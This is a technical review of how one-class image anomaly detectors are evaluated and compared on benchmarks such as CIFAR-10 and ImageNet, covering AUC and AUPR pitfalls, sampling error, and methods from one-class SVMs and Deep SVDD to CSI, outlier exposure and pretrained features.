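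The test's designer determines the numerator by choosing the anomalies. Suppose the normal images have medium brightness and the anomalies are darker. The best anomaly score then increases as images get darker. If the designer keeps the same normal images but switches to brighter anomalies, the best score increases as images get brighter, and the detector that was ideal for the darker anomalies does worse than chance.

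In a CIFAR-10 test with dogs as the normal class, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is the density of an equal mixture of the nine other classes. A detector trained only on dogs has no information about this mixture, so at best it can learn the denominator. The review by Ruff and colleagues describes a rule that flags an input where the normal density is low. This rule matches the likelihood ratio only if the numerator is constant, which would require anomalies to be spread evenly over all possible images, and images of frogs and trucks are not. So even a perfect estimate of the density of dog images may not give the highest AUC, and a detector that uses some information about the nine other classes can score higher.

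A detector can also get a high AUC by picking up a difference between the two groups that has nothing to do with the anomaly. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, found a clear case outside image recognition. They tested detectors on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. In the faulty runs, the fault began a third of the way through. One detector had a high AUC when they compared moments after the fault with moments before it, but its scores also separated early from late moments in runs without a fault. When they compared each faulty moment with the same moment of a fault-free run, the detector's average AUC was 0.539.

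Evidence from Paplhám and colleagues suggests that the choice of anomalies doesn't change the ranking of methods much. They ranked fourteen methods for estimating the uncertainty of CIFAR-10 classifiers, first with CIFAR-100 images as anomalies and then with images from less similar collections. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92. All of these methods worked with classifiers trained on ten labelled classes, so the result may not apply to detectors that learn from one class. The methods' AUCs could also differ between the two tests even if their order stays similar.

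The likelihood ratio takes no account of how well a classifier handles an image. In the same experiment, the team also ranked the methods by how well they identified the images on which the classifier fell furthest short of the best possible prediction. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the CIFAR-100 ranking. A method can therefore be good at separating two collections of images but poor at finding the inputs on which more training would help the classifier.

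### AUCs below 0.5

An AUC below 0.5 means that normal images tend to get higher anomaly scores than anomalies do. The scores may reflect a real difference between the two groups, but they rank them in the wrong order. Golan and El-Yaniv report several such cases. ADGAN, which scores an image by its distance from the closest match that an image-generating network can produce, had an AUC of 0.378 with trucks as the normal class and 0.390 with automobiles. DAGMM averaged 0.269 with Fashion-MNIST pullovers as the normal class. A plausible reason for ADGAN's low AUCs is that a plain photograph of another class, such as an airplane against the sky, is easier to imitate than a detailed photograph of a truck.

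Reversing the scores would turn an AUC of 37.8 into 62.2. But nobody could know that a reversal was needed without labelled anomalies, which the protocol withholds from the detector. Reversing ADGAN's scores for every class wouldn't help either, since its AUC was above 60 for the other five classes where it beat chance.

Something related seems to have happened with the one-class support vector machine on raw pixels. With automobiles as the normal class, Hendrycks and colleagues report an AUC of 40.9, while Golan and El-Yaniv report 51.3. Golan and El-Yaniv chose the settings in hindsight to maximise the AUC, which they acknowledge is an unfair advantage. One setting controls how quickly the similarity between two images fades with distance. At the extreme, hardly any two photographs count as similar, so nearly all test images get the same score and the AUC is close to 50. If the more informative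 settings all tend to rank automobiles as more anomalous than other images, this uninformative setting has the highest AUC. The published precision figures support this explanation.

### AUPR on the same scores

If π is the base rate, the share of anomalies among all test images, the precision at threshold t is

$$\mathrm{precision}(t) = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}(t)}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}(t) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}(t)}$$

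Random scoring has equal TPR and FPR at every threshold, so its precision is always π, the proportion of positives in the test set. Its AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against TPR, is therefore also π.

In the example with seven images, the precision is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6 as the threshold passes each of the four anomalies. The average of these values, a common way of computing the AUPR, is 0.85. With ten copies of each anomaly, the values become 1, 1, 30/31 and 40/42, and their average rises to 0.98. The detector hasn't improved, and its AUC is still 0.75.

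This effect accounts for most of the raw-pixel support vector machine's AUPR of 94.2 on CIFAR-10. Golan and El-Yaniv report AUPR in two versions in their supplement. "AUPR-out" counts anomalies as positive and "AUPR-in" counts normal images as positive. The 94.2 is the AUPR-out, and the AUPR-in for the same method is 25.2. Here are the averages for several of their methods, next to the values for random scoring:

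| Method on CIFAR-10 | AUC | AUPR, anomalies positive | AUPR, normal images positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scoring | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| DAGMM | 53.1 | 90.8 | 12.1 |
| ADGAN | 55.3 | 91.5 | 13.0 |
| One-class support vector machine, raw pixels | 62.0 | 94.2 | 25.2 |
| Geometric transformations | 86.0 | 97.7 | 52.7 |

All three columns are computed from the same rankings of the same photographs. With anomalies as positives, a random ranking already scores 90, so the weakest and strongest methods are only 7 points apart, compared with 33 points in AUC. With normal images as positives, the gap is 41 points, and even the best method reaches only 52.7, because many of the 9,000 anomalies are among the images it ranks as most normal.

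Tied scores very probably account for part of the 4.2 points by which the support vector machine exceeds random scoring. With automobiles as the normal class, its AUC was 51.3, but its AUPR-out was 95.1 and its AUPR-in was 56.2, which are strangely high for a detector that barely beats chance. If the detector had recognised 2.6 percent of the automobiles as clearly normal and given every other image the same score, its AUC would be 51.3. The precision curve would have only a few points, and joining them with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1, would give an AUPR-out of 95.1 and an AUPR-in of 56.2, exactly as published. Trucks show a similar pattern, with an AUC of 50.6 and an AUPR-out of 95.0. Without this artefact, the two classes would have AUPR-out values near 90, and the average of 94.2 would fall by about one point.

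The two measures tend to agree better when the groups are the same size. Mittag and colleagues paired each anomalous score with a normal one, so random scoring would get about 0.5 on both measures. Their best detector had an average AUC of 0.874 and an average AUPR of 0.851. AUPR can also be much lower than AUC. In the cross-dataset test by Hendrycks and colleagues, the simple confidence score averaged 91.4 in AUC but only 63.4 in AUPR, presumably because anomalies were a minority of the test images.

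Golan and El-Yaniv suggest that AUPR may be the better choice when the proportion of anomalies is known in advance. That is reasonable when the test set is built to match a real application. But 90 percent of the test images in a CIFAR-10 task are anomalies, so its AUPR measures performance at a proportion that hardly any user will encounter.

### Sampling error

A different set of test photographs would give a slightly different AUC. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error, the typical size of this random variation. With θ for the true AUC, m anomalies and n normal images, it is

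$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (m-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{mn}}$$

Q₁ is the probability that two random anomalies both outscore one random normal image. Q₂ is the probability that one random anomaly outscores two random normal images. Both are needed because pairs that share an image are not independent. If dogs are the normal class, a single dog photograph with an unusually high anomaly score can put thousands of pairs in the wrong order.

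For a detector that scores at random, Q₁ and Q₂ are both 1/3, since each of three images is equally likely to have the highest score or the lowest. With 9,000 anomalies and 1,000 normal images, the standard error is 0.0096, or about one percentage point. If the nine million comparisons between anomalies and normal images were independent, the error would be nearly sixty times smaller.

The precision of the AUC estimate is limited mainly by the number of normal images, which is 1,000. With only 1,000 anomalies, the standard error at chance level would rise to 0.013, but even with unlimited anomalies it would fall only to 0.0091. In the 30-class ImageNet benchmark, which has 100 normal test images per task, the standard error at chance level is about 0.029.

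The standard error shrinks as the AUC approaches 1, by an amount that depends on the shape of the score distributions. If both distributions are exponential, one of the cases Hanley and McNeil examined, then Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). For a CIFAR-10 task, this gives a standard error of 0.0046 at an AUC of 0.86 and 0.0008 at an AUC of 0.99.

ADGAN's AUC of 48.1 with cats as the normal class is within two standard errors of 50, so it could easily be due to chance. Its AUC of 37.8 with trucks as the normal class is more than twelve standard errors below 50, too far to be explained by an unlucky draw of test images.

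The "±" values in papers often do not include sampling error. Golan and El-Yaniv tested all five runs of their detector on the same photographs, so their standard errors reflect only the randomness of training. For automobiles, they report 95.7 ± 0.0, while the formula, with exponential scores, gives a sampling error of about 0.2 points. A single run, such as ADGAN's, is enough to estimate the sampling error but not the variation from training.

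Comparing two detectors requires the standard error of the difference between their AUCs:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{diff}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}$$

Here r is the correlation between the two AUCs. Two detectors tested on the same photographs often misrank the same ones, which makes r positive and lowers the standard error of the difference. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to estimate r from the paired ratings. For two detectors with AUCs near 0.86 on one CIFAR-10 class, the standard error of the difference is about 0.65 points if r is 0 and 0.41 points if r is 0.6. In either case, a half-point lead on a single class is weak evidence that one detector is better.

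Estimating r requires both detectors' scores for every image. A researcher who copies a rival's AUC from an older paper usually doesn't have them and must use the larger error. The benchmark average has a similar problem, because the ten class AUCs are computed on the same 10,000 photographs and their errors may not be independent.

One practical way to estimate the uncertainty in an AUC is the bootstrap, which redraws the test set many times at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the AUC each time. Mittag and colleagues redraw whole runs of the spacecraft rather than single moments because moments within a run are closely related. The equivalent for CIFAR-10 would be to redraw photographs and recompute all ten AUCs from each new set. Either way, the resulting interval accounts only for variation between samples of the same kinds of anomaly.

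## How detectors trained on one class score an image

A detector trained only on dog photographs cannot learn directly what separates a dog from a frog, so it learns another task that needs only dog photographs, such as compressing them or predicting how far they have been rotated. The anomaly score measures how badly a test image fits what the detector learned. The choice of task makes a large difference, with average AUCs on CIFAR-10 ranging from below 60 to above 94.

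### The one-class support vector machine

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) needs no neural network. It compares two images x and x′ with a Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x') = e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}$$

which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixel values move apart. The setting γ controls how fast it falls. Mathematically, the kernel assigns each image a point φ(x) in a space with a huge number of dimensions, and k(x, x′) is the inner product of two such points. Training looks for a flat boundary in that space, with nearly all n training images on one side and the origin on the other:

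$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\phi(x_i)\rangle \ge \rho-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0$$

Here w gives the direction of the boundary, ρ sets its offset from the origin, and ξᵢ is the amount by which image i falls short of it. The setting ν, between 0 and 1, is an upper limit on the share of training images that can lie outside. The anomaly score of a new image is

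$$s(x) = \rho - \langle w,\phi(x)\rangle = \rho - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)$$

where the weights αᵢ come out of the training and are zero for many images. An image therefore gets a high score if it resembles few of the training images that carry weight.

Ruff and colleagues note in their Deep SVDD paper that, with unlimited data, this boundary encloses the region where normal data are denser than some fixed level. This is almost the textbook definition of "not an anomaly". But 5,000 photographs with 3,072 pixel values each are far from unlimited data, and distance between pixel values is a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

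The method's published averages on CIFAR-10 are low and differ between papers. Hendrycks and colleagues list 58.8, Golan and El-Yaniv report 62.0, and the per-class results of Ruff and colleagues average 64.8. Ruff and colleagues first standardised the contrast of every image and reduced the pixels to their main directions of variation, and they chose γ using a small part of the test set. With trucks as the normal class, they got 75.9, against 50.6 for Golan and El-Yaniv on raw pixels, but with birds they got 50.0 against 69.1. Much of what this detector picks up is probably overall brightness and contrast.

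### Reconstruction error

If an autoencoder compresses an image x into a short code and rebuilds it as x̂, the anomaly score is the error

$$s(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

The hope is that a network trained to compress only images of dogs will compress images of frogs poorly. Training does not guarantee this, because the loss is computed only on images of dogs.

The length of the code is hard to choose. Ruff and colleagues point out that without any compression, the network can copy every input perfectly, including anomalies. If the code holds just one fixed value, the best the network can do is output the average training image. The right length is somewhere in between, but normal images alone aren't enough to determine it. In their experiments, a convolutional autoencoder averaged an AUC of 59.4 on CIFAR-10, and AnoGAN, which scores images much as ADGAN does, averaged 61.8.

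Yamaç and colleagues (2026) describe two opposite ways reconstruction can fail. The first is "join blindness". Suppose all normal data lie on two straight lines through the origin. A linear autoencoder that reproduces both lines must also reproduce every sum of points on them, and therefore the whole plane containing them. An anomaly in that plane, but on neither line, gets an error of zero. In the opposite failure, "meet preference", the code is too short. The network keeps only what the different kinds of normal image have in common, so normal images get large errors too.

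They looked for both failures in the MNIST test with the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal. Lengthening the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUC from 0.866 to 0.893, which fits the idea that the shorter code was losing normal detail. To look for anomalies that the detector misses, they set cut-offs that flagged about 5 percent of normal digits. The reconstruction error then flagged 87.6 percent of the 8s but only 12.3 percent of the 1s. A 1 looks much like a 7 without its top bar, so a network that can reconstruct a 7 can easily reconstruct a 1.

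Their remedy has two parts. During training, they disturb each normal image x to get x̃, and let the network produce a reconstruction x̂ from the disturbed version. With d as a measure of distance, the added loss is

$$d(\hat{x},x) + \max\{0,\ \beta\,d(\tilde{x},x) - d(\hat{x},\tilde{x})\}$$

The first term of the loss pulls the reconstruction towards the clean image, and the second pushes it away from the disturbed image by a margin that grows with the size of the disturbance. The second part of the method freezes this autoencoder and trains another one on its codes in the same way.

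This inner network changed the codes of many 1s, and the size of that change flagged 57.6 percent of them. It did little for the 9s, of which 87.0 percent slipped past both checks, presumably because a handwritten 9 can look a lot like a 4 or a 7. The added loss raised the AUC only from 0.893 to 0.897 (the pull term alone gave 0.895), and the inner network brought it to 0.909. (The 0.929 that the paper reports as its best result also needed masked inputs and a penalty that keeps most of the code near zero.)

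Reconstruction error can also rank images backwards. Yamaç and colleagues trained several networks, including a variational autoencoder, on sharp, high-quality photographs and tested them on degraded ones. A variational autoencoder adds randomness to the code and tends to produce smooth images. Theirs rebuilt heavily blurred photographs better than sharp ones, with roughly a ninth of the squared error, because the blur had removed the detail it could not reproduce. Its AUC averaged 0.133 over seven blur tests.

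The two-part method averaged 0.903 on the same tests. Its training disturbances included artificial blur, so blur wasn't wholly new to it. They included nothing like underwater photographs, yet it scored 0.985 on those, compared with 0.295 for a plain autoencoder. This is good evidence that the method helps with changes in how an image looks. It improves much less on earlier autoencoders on CIFAR-10, where the anomalies are new kinds of object.

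### Deep SVDD and the distance to a centre

Deep SVDD drops the reconstruction altogether. Its network φ, with weights W in L layers, turns each image into a short list of numbers, and training moves these outputs towards a fixed point c:

$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert_F^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small. The anomaly score is the squared distance that remains after training, with weights W*:

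$$s(x)=\lVert\phi(x;W^*)-c\rVert^2$$

Ruff and colleagues reason that the network can bring all dog images close to c only by finding what dogs have in common. An image without those features should then land further away.

The network could reach zero loss on the training images by sending every image to c regardless of what it shows, but the score would then be useless. Ruff and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the penalty on the weights, this "hypersphere collapse" is an optimal solution if the network's layers include bias terms (constants added to their outputs) or if training can move c. They therefore remove the bias terms and, before this training begins, fix c at the network's average output. They also avoid activation functions with an upper limit, because a unit stuck at its limit behaves like a constant. The network's starting weights come from an autoencoder trained on the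 same normal images, so this step uses no outside data.

These rules block the exact collapse, but a network can still lower the loss by discarding whatever varies among dogs, and no term in the loss rewards keeping a feature that would tell a dog from a frog. The results are consistent with this. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Deep SVDD averaged 94.8 and the one-class SVM 91.3. On CIFAR-10 both averaged 64.8, and kernel density estimation, which adds up a test image's similarities to all the training images, averaged 64.9.

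### Recognising transformations

Golan and El-Yaniv turned the one-class problem into ordinary classification by inventing the classes. They flip an image or leave it alone, shift it by a quarter of its width left, right or not at all, do the same vertically, and rotate it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations, one of which leaves the image as it was. The detector then works as follows:

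1. Apply all 72 transformations to every normal training image. The 5,000 dogs become 360,000 images, each labelled with the number of its transformation.
2. Train a classifier to name the transformation.
3. Apply the same 72 transformations T₁, …, T₇₂ to a test image and run the classifier on each result.
4. Average the softmax shares that the classifier gives to the correct answers, and reverse the sign:

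$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{72}\sum_{j=1}^{72}p\big(j\mid T_j(x)\big)$$

To recognise that a dog is upside down, the classifier has to know something about where a dog's head and legs usually are. It can't apply that knowledge to a truck, so its shares for the correct answers should drop. (The final version of the paper uses a more elaborate score. It looks at all 72 shares, not just the correct one, and compares them with the pattern that is typical for normal images under the same transformation.)

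The transformations must preserve the content of the image. Golan and El-Yaniv also tried blurring, sharpening and brightness changes, but dropped them because performance got worse. They suspect that such changes erase features the classifier needs.

### An experiment with two digits

A test on MNIST makes it clear that the score depends on the training task as much as on the image. Golan and El-Yaniv used just two transformations at a time, so that the classifier only had to tell an original digit from a changed one. They trained it on one digit and tested it on that digit and one other:

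| Normal digit | Anomaly | The change to recognise | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | Horizontal flip | 0.646 |
| 3 | 8 | Horizontal flip | 0.957 |
| 8 | 3 | Shift by 7 pixels | 0.919 |

The first two rows use the same pair of digits and the same flip, yet one detector works well and the other barely works. The reason is that an 8 looks much the same in a mirror. Write F(x) for the flipped image. The average share for the correct answers is

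$$n(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p(\text{original}\mid x)+p(\text{flipped}\mid F(x))\,\big]$$

For a perfectly symmetric image, F(x) and x are identical, so the two shares come from the same softmax output and add up to 1. Then n(x) is exactly one half, whatever the classifier has learned.

When 3 is the normal digit, the symmetry of the 8 helps the detector. The classifier learns which side of a 3 is open and gives normal images shares close to 1, while 8s get shares near one half. When 8 is the normal digit, the normal images get shares near one half. The classifier also learns almost nothing from them, so its output for a 3 can be above or below one half. The AUC is still a bit above 0.5, perhaps because handwritten 8s often lean and are not quite symmetric.

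A shift gives the classifier something to learn even from 8s, and the AUC rises to 0.919. Golan and El-Yaniv offer no further explanation, but this one seems incomplete, because a classifier could recognise a shift from the position of the ink alone, and that would work just as well on a 3. The high AUC suggests that this classifier also relied on the shape of an 8, which the task did not strictly require.

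Another of their tests supports this. They took a classifier trained on 3s and changed the pixels of a picture of a 0 step by step to raise n(x). After 200 steps, the 0 looked like a 3. Pictures that already showed a 3 hardly changed.

### Rotation and translation

Mirror symmetry matters for photographs as well as digits. Flipping a photograph of a dog facing left produces an ordinary photograph of a dog facing right, so a network asked to detect the flip mostly has to guess. Hendrycks and colleagues left flips out of the task and used mirrored copies as extra training images.

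They kept the four rotations and the shifts, by 8 pixels or none in each direction, which makes 36 combinations. Instead of one classifier with 36 classes, their network has three separate outputs: one for the rotation r, one for the vertical shift u and one for the horizontal shift v. If G is the combined transformation, the score is

$$s(x) = -\sum_{r,u,v}\Big[p_{\text{rot}}(r\mid G(x)) + p_{\text{vert}}(u\mid G(x)) + p_{\text{horiz}}(v\mid G(x))\Big]$$

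The paper prints the sum without the minus sign, but a high sum means a normal image. On CIFAR-10, the method's average AUC was 90.1. A network that predicted only the rotation averaged 83.3, so the shifts added almost seven points.

The gain was larger on the 30-class ImageNet benchmark. Rotation alone averaged 65.3, and adding the shifts raised this to 77.9. To help the network learn shapes, Hendrycks and colleagues added layers that let it compare distant parts of an image, which raised the average to 84.8. They argue that texture alone isn't enough for a network to recognise whether a zebra is upside down. Adding one more task, recognising whether the image had been resized, raised the average to 85.7.

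### Contrastive learning

The strongest of these detectors comes from Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*. It builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same photograph as belonging together. The network turns an image x into a vector z(x). Let x₊ be another version of the same photograph, made for instance by cropping it differently or changing its colours. The loss for x is

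$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z(x),z(x_+))/\kappa\big)}{\sum_{x'}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z(x),z(x'))/\kappa\big)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, κ is a fixed setting, and the sum runs over x₊ and all the other images in the batch. The loss falls when the two versions point in the same direction and the other images point elsewhere.

Earlier work had found that training a network to treat rotated copies as the same image sometimes makes the learned vectors worse. Tack and colleagues instead treat a rotated dog as a different image, and the network learns to push its vector away from the original's, as it does for any other image. They also train the network to predict the rotation, as the detectors above do.

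For a test image, the basic score uses two properties of its vector, the similarity to the closest training image x_m and the vector's length:

$$s(x) = -\max_m\ \mathrm{sim}\big(z(x_m),z(x)\big)\cdot\lVert z(x)\rVert$$

Tack and colleagues found that the length of an image's vector helps separate normal images from anomalies, even though the loss depends only on angles. They suggest that training tends to lengthen the vectors of normal images. The full detector adds up such scores over the rotated versions of the test image, adds the network's output for the correct rotation, and averages the result over random crops and similar changes.

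Transformations other than rotation can also be used. To choose one, Tack and colleagues first train an ordinary contrastive network and measure the AUC with which it separates normal images from their transformed copies. A high AUC means that the network scores the copies as unlike the normal images, and such transformations worked better in the full method. This measurement requires no real anomalies, but the transformed copies serve as artificial ones. The detector therefore relies on a guess that a rotated dog is a useful stand-in for something that isn't a dog.

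That guess works well on CIFAR-10, where the average AUC is 94.3. The average is 89.6 on the CIFAR-100 superclasses and 91.6 on the 30 ImageNet classes.

### The average scores side by side

The table lists the CIFAR-10 averages for detectors trained only on the normal class. The column for Tack and colleagues includes only results from their own runs and omits the figures they copied from earlier papers.

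| Detector | Ruff and colleagues, 2018 | Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2019 | Tack and colleagues, 2020 | Yamaç and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 64.8 | 62.0 | 58.8 | – | – |
| Plain autoencoder | 59.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Deep SVDD | 64.8 | – | 64.8 | – | 64.8 |
| 72 transformations | – | 86.0 | 82.3 | – | – |
| Rotation | – | – | 83.3 | 88.4 | – |
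| Rotation and translation | – | – | 90.1 | 89.8 | – |
| CSI | – | – | – | 94.3 | – |
| Two-part autoencoder | – | – | – | – | 71.7 |

It's unclear why the two figures for the 72 transformations differ. An early version of Golan and El-Yaniv's paper used the plain average of softmax shares and reported 85.2, so the simpler score lowers the result by less than a point and can't explain the drop to 82.3. Hendrycks and colleagues give no source for their 82.3, and their class results match neither version of the paper. They most likely reran the method with a different network or different training.

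Changing the network can shift a detector's average score by three to five points. When Tack and colleagues ran the rotation detector on another network, its average rose from 83.3 to 88.4. GOAD, another detector that learns from transformed images, fell from a published 88.2 to 85.1. Golan and El-Yaniv also mention that a larger network improved their results on CIFAR-10. So a lead of three or four points may come from the network rather than the detection method, unless both methods ran on the same network. CSI's 4.5-point lead doesn't have this problem, because Tack and colleagues ran it and its rivals on the same type of network.

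Recent work on reconstruction hasn't closed the gap to the detectors that learn from transformations. In the comparison by Yamaç and colleagues, the best competing method was TOLL, a 2025 autoencoder that favours compact codes, which scored 69.6. Their own method scores 71.3 with the push-and-pull loss alone, and the second autoencoder adds only 0.4 points, though it helps with all ten normal classes. These figures are more likely too high than too low, because the validation set contained labelled anomalies. CSI's average from 2020 is still more than 22 points higher, a gap several times the difference that changing the network made in the reruns by Tack and colleagues.

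## Outlier images, pretrained features and test labels as outside help

Nearly all detectors that beat CSI's AUC of 94.3 on CIFAR-10 learned from something besides images of the normal class. Some trained with photographs that stand in for anomalies, and others started from a network pretrained on a large outside dataset. A detector can also benefit from test labels, usually because its developers used them to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Two detectors with the same AUC may therefore have solved quite different problems.

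### Training with outlier images

Outlier exposure means training a detector with outside images that stand in for anomalies. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues took these images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, after removing any that belong to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

The simplest way to use the outliers is to train an ordinary classifier with two classes, "normal" and "outlier". Let q(x) be the share it gives to "outlier", x₁, …, xₙ the normal training images and u₁, …, u_m the outliers. With equal weight on the two groups, the training loss is

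$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1-q(x_i)\big)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log q(u_j)$$

and q(x) then serves as the anomaly score. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible q is

$$q^*(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{outlier}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{outlier}}(x)+p_{\mathrm{normal}}(x)}$$

This score increases with p_outlier/p_normal, so it ranks images in the same order as that ratio. An ideal detector would use the same likelihood ratio, but with the test anomalies in place of the outliers. The more closely the outliers resemble those anomalies, the better they work as a substitute.

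Hendrycks and colleagues trained such a classifier as their supervised baseline, using focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies correctly. Its average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 87.3, below the 90.1 of their rotation-and-translation detector, which was trained without outliers.

They then combined the two approaches. The network still had to name the transformation of each normal image, but for outliers it had to give every possible answer the same share. For the rotation output, this amounts to adding the loss

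$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r}\log p_{\mathrm{rot}}\big(r\mid G(u)\big)$$

for an outlier u under transformation G. The loss is smallest when all four rotations get a share of one quarter. If training succeeded perfectly, the shares for the three correct answers would add up to 3 for a normal image and to 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.92, for an outlier. The combined detector averaged 95.6 and beat both of its parts on all ten classes.

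On the 30-class ImageNet benchmark, the supervised baseline did much worse. Its outliers came from ImageNet-22K, a larger version of the dataset, excluding the 1,000 standard classes, which include the benchmark's 30. The baseline averaged 56.1, compared with 85.7 for the self-supervised detector. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that self-supervision could surpass full supervision.

That conclusion looks doubtful now. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of classifier with the same outlier data and got 97.5, or 97.7 with the ordinary loss above. Their CIFAR-10 averages were 95.8 and 96.1. These results suggest that the original 56.1 understates what a classifier can do with outlier images. They couldn't establish why the original baseline had done so badly, because its code was not public, but they suggest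 that its training batches may not have contained equal numbers of normal images and outliers.

### How much the outliers contribute

An ordinary classifier has an obvious weakness as an anomaly detector. It separates dogs from the outliers it has seen, so something unlike either group can fall on the dog side of the boundary. Ruff and colleagues therefore compared it with a "hypersphere classifier", which keeps normal images close together. The network φ gives an image the probability exp(−‖φ(x)‖²) of being normal, so the loss is

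$$\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2\ \text{ for a normal image},\qquad -\log\big(1-e^{-\lVert\phi(u)\rVert^2}\big)\ \text{ for an outlier}$$

Without outliers, this is Deep SVDD with its centre at zero. With them, its average AUC was 95.9 on CIFAR-10 and 97.3 on ImageNet, a fraction of a point below the ordinary classifier. Deep SVDD itself averages 64.8 on CIFAR-10, so nearly all of the improvement came with the outliers, and the choice between these two losses made little difference.

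(The lead over the older self-supervised detector on ImageNet is harder to interpret. Ruff and colleagues list its 85.7 as a result with outlier exposure, but Hendrycks and colleagues present that figure as the result of adding a resizing task and mention outliers only for the supervised baseline. The comparison therefore seems to be between a classifier that had outliers and a detector that didn't.)

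On the ImageNet benchmark, just 64 random outlier images took the classifier past the 85.7. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) extended these experiments and found that about 256 were enough to beat CSI's 91.6. With fewer than about 32, the hypersphere classifier did better than the ordinary classifier on ImageNet, as one would expect if so few outliers leave most kinds of anomaly uncovered. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier needed only eight outliers to match it.

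Ruff and colleagues suspect that a single photograph contains many useful examples at different scales, from fine texture to overall layout. To test this, they blurred the 64 outliers, which removes the fine detail first, and the AUC dropped quickly even with slight blurring. That fits the explanation, although blurring also lets the classifier learn a shortcut, treating blurred images as outliers and sharp ones as normal.

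Outlier images help much less when the anomalies are not ordinary objects. Pictures of cats and trucks, for example, contain little information about what a scratched screw looks like. With random photographs as outliers, the hypersphere classifier reached an AUC of about 70 on MVTec-AD, the collection of factory defects, and the ordinary classifier reached 66, while the best specialised method reached about 99.

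The CIFAR-10 result may also be inflated because the outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10's own images, including the test anomalies, were selected. Ruff and colleagues state that the outliers include no examples of the anomaly classes. But the procedure they describe removes the images in the two CIFAR datasets, which may well leave other pictures of trucks and frogs. The ImageNet test is cleaner because it excludes whole classes, and the classifier did at least as well there.

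### Pretrained features

A network that has learned to recognise many kinds of object turns an image into a list of numbers, or features, and images of similar things tend to have similar features. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features φ(xᵢ) of the normal training images and scores a new image by its average distance to the k closest ones:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert$$

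Here N_k(x) is the set of the k nearest training images. The detector does no training on the normal class. DN2, which works this way with a network trained on ImageNet, averages 92.5 on CIFAR-10. Kernel density estimation, which also just compares a test image with the training images, averaged 64.9 without pretrained features. Most of DN2's advantage therefore comes from the features rather than the scoring rule.

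Other detectors adapt the pretrained network to the normal class. PANDA continues to train it with the Deep SVDD loss, with precautions against the collapse that this loss allows, and reaches an average AUC of 96.2. When it also trains on outlier images, the average rises to 98.9.

Park, Seo and Kim (2025), in *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*, use DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, as a "teacher". A "student" network is trained on normal images alone to reproduce the vector with which the teacher summarises each image. The squared difference between the two vectors serves as the anomaly score, because it is large for kinds of images the student was not trained on. A second student is used to detect small local defects. The detector's average AUC on CIFAR-10 is 99.3. GeneralAD, an earlier detector with the same type of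 teacher network, also scores 99.3, and a nearest-neighbour detector in the same table scores 97.7.

The choice of pretrained network can matter more than the method built on it. Park and colleagues ran a harder test in which five CIFAR-10 classes were normal and five anomalous. Transformaly, an older detector, scored 93.6 with its original network, while the new method scored 97.8 with DINOv2. When they gave Transformaly a DINOv2 network too, it reached 98.2. The new method fell to 93.3 with a smaller version of DINOv2.

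Two studies outside one-versus-rest testing also found that detection performance depends on the pretrained network. In *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025), a detector given only a few normal images had an AUC of 73.1 with an older convolutional network and 96.1 with DINOv3. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports that, across many pretrained networks, ImageNet classification accuracy accounts for 91 percent of the variation in anomaly detection performance. So when a paper introduces a detector along with a newer network, the AUC alone doesn't show which of the two caused an improvement.

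### Describing the normal class in words

CLIP is a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. It turns images and text into vectors of the same kind, so that a photograph and a fitting caption point in similar directions. Liznerski and colleagues used it to detect anomalies without any training images. For dogs as the normal class, they compared each test image with two phrases, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of something". If a and b are the image's similarities to these phrases, the anomaly score is

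$$s(x)=\frac{e^{100b}}{e^{100a}+e^{100b}}$$

In an invented example, an image with similarities a = 0.27 and b = 0.22 gets a score of 0.007, and one with a = 0.21 and b = 0.22 gets 0.73. Because the score always rises with b − a, the AUC depends only on that difference.

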